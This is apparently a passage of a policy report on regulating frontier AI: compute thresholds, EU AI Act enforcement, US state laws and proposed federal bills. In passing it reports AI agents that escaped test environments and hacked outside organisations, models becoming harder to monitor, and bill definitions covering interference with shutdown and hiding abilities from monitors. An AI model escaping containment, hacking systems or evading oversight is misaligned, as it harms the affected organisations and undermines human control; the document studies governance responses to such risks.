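Even among the 33, only nine estimates are of high precision, and ten are speculative. Where a developer has published too little for a calculation, Epoch AI often infers the compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known figures, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵, for example, so an error of that size could place the model on either side of the threshold. The duty to notify matters because outsiders cannot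 enforce a compute threshold from public information alone.

Two models on the list exceed 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

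If these forecasts are roughly right, a fixed threshold will soon cover many models that are no longer at the frontier. But the burden on regulators may grow more slowly than the number of models, because a regulator that already knows a company's procedures does not have to start again with each release. The 33 models came from twelve companies, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

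### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who headed the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, objected to using compute to decide which models to cover. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether a model's risks really change at a particular amount of compute. No model in use at the time met the criteria in the American order. Hooker took this as a sign that regulators were preparing for dangers they imagined in future models and neglecting the harm done by existing ones. She called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

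Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on her essay, is milder. It suggests thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting operations, and other tests alongside compute or instead of it. The Commission's guidelines have since supplied much of the detail on counting.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a very crude measure of risk. More training compute usually lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss usually makes the model more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more damage. Each of these relationships is loose, and the damage a model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

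Heim and Koessler defend compute as a measure for practical reasons. A developer can calculate easily, before training starts, how much compute a model will use. It might deliberately lower a model's test score, but it cannot easily reduce compute without making the model worse. Compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold exempts small firms. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute as a first filter to select models for notification and testing. The test results should then determine which precautions the developer must take. They compare this with ecological risk assessment in the United States, where officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then study a site closely.

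This answers much of Hooker's criticism, since a crude measure is acceptable if little depends on it. The American order required reports but no particular safety measures. The EU's threshold brings heavier obligations, including reducing risks and protecting the model against theft, so more depends on getting it right. Heim and Koessler think the EU can still follow their scheme if it adjusts those obligations to the test results.

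But the filter can also miss dangerous models, which nobody outside the company may then ever test. Catching a harmless model is a less serious error, because the developer loses some time and, at least in the EU, can argue that the model should not be covered. Heim and Koessler's case therefore depends on few dangerous models falling below the threshold, and several changes in how developers build AI have made that less certain.

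### More ability from less training

The oldest of these changes is the improvement in algorithmic efficiency. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, show how fast this can happen. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the small o3-mini equalled the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took more than 10²⁵ operations to train and o3-mini took fewer. If so, o1 is above the EU's threshold and o3-mini is below it, even though they were equally good at those tasks.

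Lowering the threshold every year would increase the number of companies a regulator has to supervise. A dollar buys about twice as much computing every two years, so even a fixed threshold will reach smaller and smaller companies, which Heim and Koessler point out is a reason to raise it. A regulator would have to decide whether it worries more about what a model can do or about how many firms it can supervise.

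Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to decide which computation to count. Developers use it after the main training run to reward a model for good answers, and o1 relied on it heavily. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main run, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that industry observers now put the share at 10 to 20%, and that many expect it to grow. If later training made up 20% of the total, a model whose main run took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed the EU's threshold, but not if only the main run counted.

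The EU's broader method therefore looks better suited to current models, but it cannot fully account for how much improvements made after the main training run raise a model's ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can raise ability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On those figures, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Koessler suggest setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for such gains in the future.

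No way of counting training compute includes inference, the computing a model does when it answers a user. A reasoning model often does better on a hard problem if its user pays for more inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that extra inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. A law could try to count inference too, but whether it covered a model would then depend on how each customer used the model.

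This has limits. Ord notes that a model of GPT-4's level, if given 100,000 times its usual computing power, might be unable to use most of it. The extra computing also costs money for every answer, whereas training is paid for once.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count inference among "non-model gains", their term for improvements that do not come from the underlying model. Most of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and the others at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim and Koessler wrote their defence of thresholds. In one of their examples, a new way of combining many attempts at an answer allowed a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to match o3-mini. Training a model of that size on 36 trillion tokens, the most in any of the Commission's worked examples, would take less than 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under a tenth of the EU's threshold. But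 OpenAI has not published o3-mini's training compute, so the size of the gap in training compute that the technique made up for is unknown.

The paper also describes gains from the software around a model. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Once someone works out how to build such a system, others can copy the method freely. Most products built on a model do not significantly extend what it can do, but a developer cannot test every combination of model and software in advance.

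Restricted data or equipment can also make a system more capable. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. That is the gap between 10²³, where the EU starts to regard a model as general-purpose, and California's threshold of 10²⁶. The gain presumably applies only to tasks the data cover, and few organisations hold secret data on pathogens or weapons. For those that do, training compute could be almost useless as a guide to what their systems can do.

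This evidence supports Hooker's warning that the link between compute and risk would change. It also counts against Heim and Koessler's expectation that later improvements would not let a model catch up with others trained on far more compute, although the known cases mostly concern mathematics and coding. Their threshold is still useful as a filter. Extra inference and better software also help large models, so the largest training runs remain a likely place for new abilities to appear first. Regulators can use it to identify those runs in advance, but it should not be the only way a model comes to their attention.

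### Measuring ability, users or cost

Testing a model for dangerous abilities would come much closer to measuring the risk. A law could cover any model that gave substantial help with building a biological weapon, for instance, however little training it had needed. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and some dangers may arise during training. Experts also disagree about which results should cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law. Tests are therefore more useful for deciding what a covered developer must do than for deciding whom to cover.

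The number of users indicates how many people a fault could affect. The EU already uses this measure for online platforms, which face extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. It is also one of the criteria in Annex XIII. Heim and Koessler suggest adding it to a compute threshold to catch the most widely used models. User numbers would not be enough on their own, because a model has no users during training and a single criminal may be enough to cause a disaster. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a regulator could not have judged that risk by counting customers.

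A cost threshold protects small developers more directly. SB 1047 combined one of $100 million with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of that size would cost about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about chip rental prices. At that price, a model could have crossed the compute threshold without being covered by the bill. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million pays for a larger training run, so a fixed cost threshold gradually exempts more powerful models.

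Researchers have also proposed "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms. It should track a model's ability better than raw compute does, but it requires measuring how much the algorithms have improved. A developer and a regulator could easily disagree about that measurement, whereas both can count chips and hours.

### Regulating the company instead

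Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would base coverage on the company instead of the model. For example, a law could cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The law would then apply to the company's activities as a whole. In the United States, five to ten firms work at the frontier.

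Their argument begins with the weaknesses of compute thresholds. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, around the time of the SB 1047 veto. The model outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and coding, but it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, even though OpenAI was one of the most obvious targets for such a law. Under a spending test, regulators would not need to decide whether a particular small model was covered.

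Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe dangers that are not tied to any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, and a foreign government could use it to build powerful models. An employee might sabotage the company's security systems. Hundreds of small models working together might do what none could do alone. A rule that applied only to models above a set size could miss all of these dangers, whereas a rule for companies could require proper security and staff vetting throughout the business.

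They compare AI developers with banks, which face different rules according to their size because financial products change quickly and a failure in one part of a bank can spread to the rest. American regulators instead approve medicines one at a time. A drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, while an AI developer can change its model or the software around it at any time.

The proposal's weakness is that spending measures a company's size rather than what it has built. At Heim and Koessler's price, a firm could train a model with 10²⁶ operations for less than $100 million. Staff and experiments would add a great deal, but an efficient developer might still stay under the $1 billion limit. A small company that removed the safeguards from someone else's open-weight model would also stay under it. Large firms might argue over which research counts, or divide the work among affiliates,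 so the law would have to treat related companies as one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration, and say that a law could use spending on compute instead, or accept either measure. A law could also apply to any company that passes a spending limit or trains a model above a compute threshold, which would cover large developers' small models as well as an unusually large model from a smaller firm. It would still not cover a cheap but dangerous model from a small firm, unless regulators could designate the model, as they can in the EU.

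California's SB 53 already tests both the model and the company, but its heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both tests. A developer must have trained a model, or begun to train one, with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its revenue must have exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is a doubtful test because a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had nothing to sell yet would avoid the heavier duties, however large its models were.

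## What must developers of the largest models do under current law?

A developer whose model passes the EU's compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and then has duties for as long as the model is on the market. California has imposed lighter duties since January 2026, and New York will follow in January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model, but the EU can order a company to withdraw one.

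### The EU's duties for the most advanced models

Under the EU AI Act, all developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, share some of it with companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* sets out. The developer must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and secure both the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it.

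These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI that escapes human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). EUbusiness reports that developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

Article 55 does not specify which tests a developer must run or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant companies have signed, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione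 europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Meta refused to sign in 2025.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company first writes a framework for handling systemic risk. The framework defines tiers of risk, for instance by how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and states which tiers the company considers acceptable. The company then tests each new model against the tiers, and if the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is as safe as an earlier model that has been through the process or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company sends the AI Office a report with its results and its reasons for releasing the model. The Office does not have to approve the report.

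The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, based on the type of harm. A company has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten to report a death, and fifteen to report other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Commitment 8 of the chapter covers who inside the company is responsible for this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: managing a risk, supporting and monitoring that work, checking that it is adequate, and overseeing the whole process. The people who hold them must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. If the responsibilities were not divided, the manager who wants to release a model might also be the only person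 judging whether it is safe.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. The AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and a developer discuss how the developer tests for and reduces risks. The office still prefers this method, but since 2 August 2026 it has had stronger powers to use when these talks are not enough.

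The Office can demand documents and information. It can also evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and the developer must give them access. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

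A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 adds procedural detail. It covers the technical means of access to a model and the selection of experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A company facing a fine can see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings, so any fine is likely to take many months to impose.

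Employees can also report violations to the Office confidentially, and companies that build on a model can complain to it about the model's developer. The software firm in the hiring example could do this if its supplier withheld documents that the Act entitles the firm to. A complaint can give the Office grounds to open an inquiry, according to Mondaq, but it does not establish that anyone broke the law.

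### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August.

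The Commission sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission did not send requests to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Many had published little or nothing about their training data.

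If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine.

Virkkunen did not say which companies had received the safety questions. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's case was the Hugging Face attack, and in Anthropic's case a model gained access to three organisations' systems. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. But the AI Office considered the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

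The Commission sent both companies further questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their precautions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By late November there was no public sign of a decision against either company, or of a fine.

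### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Act exempts research and testing, and both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law's drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service by its developer.

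An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The wording of Article 55 gives the Commission's position some support, because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission would also have an easier case if the escaped model was already on sale in the EU, since its developer would already have duties for it.

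Even if the Commission is right, its reading has a practical weakness. The most useful precaution is to isolate the model properly before a test begins, but under this reading the AI Office could punish a company for failing to do so only after the model escaped. The Office can still ask questions earlier, and its requests cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If a company refused to answer on the ground that the Act exempts testing, the Court of Justice might eventually have to decide.

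### American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the law's main requirements. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it every year. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a report on the model's abilities, limitations and safety assessment results.

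New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought the two closer. According to her announcement, developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
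|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
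| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

EU fines can be much larger than California's. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could face an EU fine of $600 million, compared with a maximum of about $1 million per violation in California.

The states also define an incident more narrowly than the table suggests. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model seems to count only if it leads to death or injury. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so California would probably have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its safety controls. Under the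 EU's Code, a serious cyberattack is enough to require a report.

SB 53 goes further than most rules by covering large developers' internal use of their models. Every three months, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use. The state can therefore learn about unreleased models, but only what developers choose to include in the summary.

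Illinois will go further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law that deals mainly with whistleblowers and reporting risks inside the company. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, includes both in an overview of state laws.

### The White House Accord

There is no comparable federal law. Tam notes that the Trump administration has mostly favoured voluntary safeguards and that Congress has not passed bills to require audits and incident reports. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

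The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). If a company dismissed its auditor, the government could criticise it but could not fine it for breaking the accord. Auditors may also be reluctant to publish bad news about a company that selects and pays them. However, the accord covers the whole country, which no state law can, and Congress could later turn its main elements into a statute.

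### Describing a plan, checking it and stopping a model

Upstream, these laws mainly require developers to write down how they manage risk and tell an authority when something goes wrong. The EU also learns of a very large model before its release, and often before training is finished. But requiring developers to describe a safety plan doesn't give anyone else the power to check it, and someone who finds a fault in the plan may still be unable to stop the model.

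SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe their plans, and it leaves the contents largely to them. A developer that published a weak plan and kept to it would probably comply. One that promised a demanding test and then skipped it could face a penalty, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company can change its plan, but it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. Publication still has some value because it lets journalists, researchers and investors compare companies' plans.

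SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is important because outsiders will often need someone inside the company to tell them whether it follows its plan. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and they can sue an employer that retaliates against them. Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce the rest of the law.

Audits make the state less dependent on whistleblowers. An auditor in Illinois could discover that a company had skipped a test it had promised to run. But a compliance audit checks whether a company did what it was supposed to do, so a company can pass even if its tests would miss a dangerous ability.

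Only the EU combines all three elements, because its AI Office can read the developer's plan, test the model and order changes or a withdrawal. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can evaluate a model before release, though the developer does not have to wait for the evaluation. An order would apply only to the EU market, so the developer could keep training the model, using it internally and selling it elsewhere. It would also have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. A company might still fix a problem everywhere to avoid losing European customers.

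### The problem of self-declaration

Even in the EU, most of what the regulator knows comes from the developer. The developer calculates its own training compute and notifies the Commission. It also defines the risk tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are acceptable. A developer that made an honest mistake at any of these steps could release a dangerous model even though its paperwork was complete.

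Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made this criticism in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They ask the EU to build up the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They also urge the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and withdrawals.

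The record so far partly supports the critics. Members of the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, warned in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. The European Commission had called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss cases in which developers had lost control of models. OpenAI and Anthropic did report their incidents, before the Commission could have punished them for failing to do so. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so this is little evidence of what a company would do if it thought nobody else would find out.

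The Commission is trying to become less dependent on developers. It is building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. It will also need people. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Epoch AI's list of models above the EU threshold came from twelve companies, so that is about three people per company, and some of them presumably do other work. Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, a figure that appears in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

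Even with more staff, an evaluator would still need some cooperation from the company. It can test the model it receives, but it has to trust that the company has handed over the right version and disclosed every training run.

### Cost and conflicting rules

Developers object that the rules are expensive and unclear. When Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Even a routine request from the AI Office can take a lot of work. Mätzler remarks that the office's first one, titled "Simple request for information", was more complicated than its title suggested. Mondaq advises companies to check each answer internally before sending it, since an incomplete or misleading reply can lead to a fine.

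For the largest companies, writing frameworks and reports costs little compared with training a frontier model. Delay may matter more to them, because a rival can release its model in the meantime. The burden is heavier for smaller developers in the EU, where the duties for models with systemic risk have no revenue test like California's. A start-up with one very large model must evaluate and secure it much as Google must.

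The other complaint is that each government writes its own rules. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. President Trump also objects to differing state laws, and in December 2025 ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

The rules are different but mostly compatible. If a thief stole a model's weights and someone was injured as a result, the developer might have to report the incident within three days in New York, five in the EU and fifteen in California. It could meet all three deadlines by reporting to everyone within three days, but it would have to apply three definitions of an incident and fill in three sets of forms while still dealing with the theft. A shared form and a common definition would save effort without weakening any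 of the laws. A federal law that replaced the state ones would save more, but it could end Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

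## Could governments require permission to train, or cap training?

No law now in force in the EU or the United States requires developers to get permission before training a model. A licensing law would require it, and a cap would forbid the largest training runs outright.

Some early supporters of licences came from the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing requirements like those common in other high-risk industries, as *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also asked senators for a licensing regime. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then proposed one that would have tied each licence to risk management, testing before release and incident reporting, but Congress did not enact it.

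### What a developer would have to show

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) describe how such licences could work. They distinguish a licence to develop a model from a licence to release one widely, and either could apply to a single model or to the whole company. They thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023, and would reserve it for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that milder rules could not control.

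Before training, the applicant has no model to test, so most of its evidence would concern the company. It would have to show that it could protect the weights from theft, kept a register of risks and incidents, and had assessed the risks of the planned run. It might add a forecast of the model's abilities based on smaller models. The authority could approve the run on condition that the developer stopped partway to test a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model. Refusal would do the developer the least harm at this stage, because it could revise its plan and use its chips for something else in the meantime, but this is also when the authority would know least about the model.

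Once training ends, staff usually start using the model themselves, often to write code for the next one. Anderljung and colleagues point out that this blurs the line between development and deployment, and that some models may never be meant for the public. They do not propose a separate licence for internal use, but their argument supports one. At this stage, the developer could submit results from tests of dangerous abilities and of whether the model reliably does what the developer intends, along with a plan for isolating and monitoring it. If the application failed, the developer would have to store the weights securely and not use the model. Such a licence would have done little about the Hugging Face attack unless it also covered testing.

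An application to release the model would need the most evidence. Anderljung and colleagues want outside experts to examine the model first, with enough time and access to test it as a real user would, and to send their findings to the regulator. The conditions of release would depend on the risk. A model that was very unlikely to cause severe harm, even after later improvements, would need no extra restrictions, while inconclusive results would call for more caution. An authority could, for example, approve a hosted version but forbid the developer to publish the weights. The developer would already have paid for the training, so a refusal would be expensive. It could still profit from using the model internally, unless that also required a licence.

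The paper deliberately does not specify which agency should decide. The agency could withdraw a licence if the developer stopped meeting the standards, as financial authorities can with banks.

Medicines are the usual comparison for a release licence, since a company can sell a drug only after proper testing. Experimental aircraft are closer to a training licence. In the United States, they need a special certificate to fly and operate under restrictions, even when the flights are only for research. But an aviation authority can ground an aircraft, and an aircraft can't be copied quickly, as an AI model can. Regulators of medicines and aircraft also have established tests, while Anderljung and colleagues found that frontier AI lacked robust ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection also applies here, because a drug stays the same after approval and an AI model may not.

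### The bills before Congress

No bill in Congress would create the full scheme, but several contain parts of it. These bills differ mainly in whether the government could stop a model before anything went wrong.

| Bill | Power over training and internal use | Power over release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Developer must join a federal testing programme | No release without taking part | Introduced September 2025, referred to a Senate committee |
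| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | None | Shutdown orders after an incident | Introduced July 2026, in a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Emergency orders | Emergency orders | Introduced summer 2026, under revision |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause on advanced development until a new agency exists | Ban on superintelligence | Introduced September 2026 |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ban on models that can improve themselves, until safeguards exist | Criminal penalties for unauthorised systems | Announced |

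Hawley and Blumenthal's newer bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), comes closest to a release licence. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Any developer who failed to do so could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

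A developer would have to take part in the programme before releasing a model, but would not have to pass any test. If the department found that a model could help terrorists, it would report this formally and recommend precautions, but the bill gives it no power to keep the model off the market. Within 360 days, the department would also have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including licensing requirements, and develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, welcomes the bill as a foundation for stronger controls in its post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

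The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) deals with systems already in use. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users and shut it down completely.

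The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". The term includes unintended conduct that killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage, as well as interference with a shutdown or a system hiding its abilities from a monitor. The company would have to preserve the weights, so a shutdown would not destroy the model. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but this request would not suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

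Lieu and Moran's AI kill switch bill exempts incidents that occur during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore questions whether it would cover the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before they introduced the bill. The bill defines testing as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped that environment. But the attack also involved a model that OpenAI had not released, and the bill covers only systems offered to others.

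The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would apply earlier. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would require audits and incident reports, and create an under secretary of commerce who could license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the bill as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The original version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements in areas such as audits. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws with stronger protections, but she has not yet published a revised bill.

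The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence may cover current models, depending on how many criteria a system has to meet and how fully. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without permission, and current models already do both to some extent. Representative Ro Khanna supports the bill and has announced his own, which would put independent auditors inside every frontier developer, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

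### After the November elections

Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before then. He will be in a better position afterwards, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and will control the new House.

Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast. A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Wiblin thinks a bill on AI could probably win those votes. Overriding a presidential veto would take eleven Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Before the elections, President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has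 said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

Wiblin expects narrower measures to do better. He mentions incident reporting, requirements to protect weights from theft, and perhaps kill switches, some of which Congress could attach to spending bills that a president would find hard to refuse. He thinks only another shock, at least as great as the Hugging Face attack, would produce a majority large enough to slow development against the president's wishes.

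Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 currently provides for voluntary government testing of frontier models up to 30 days before release. A draft allowed up to 90 days, but the government shortened the period after the industry objected. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) stresses that the order does not require developers to get approval, although the government used export-control powers to restrict two Anthropic models ten days after Trump signed it.

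### A ceiling on training

The most detailed proposal for a cap is a draft international agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be declared.

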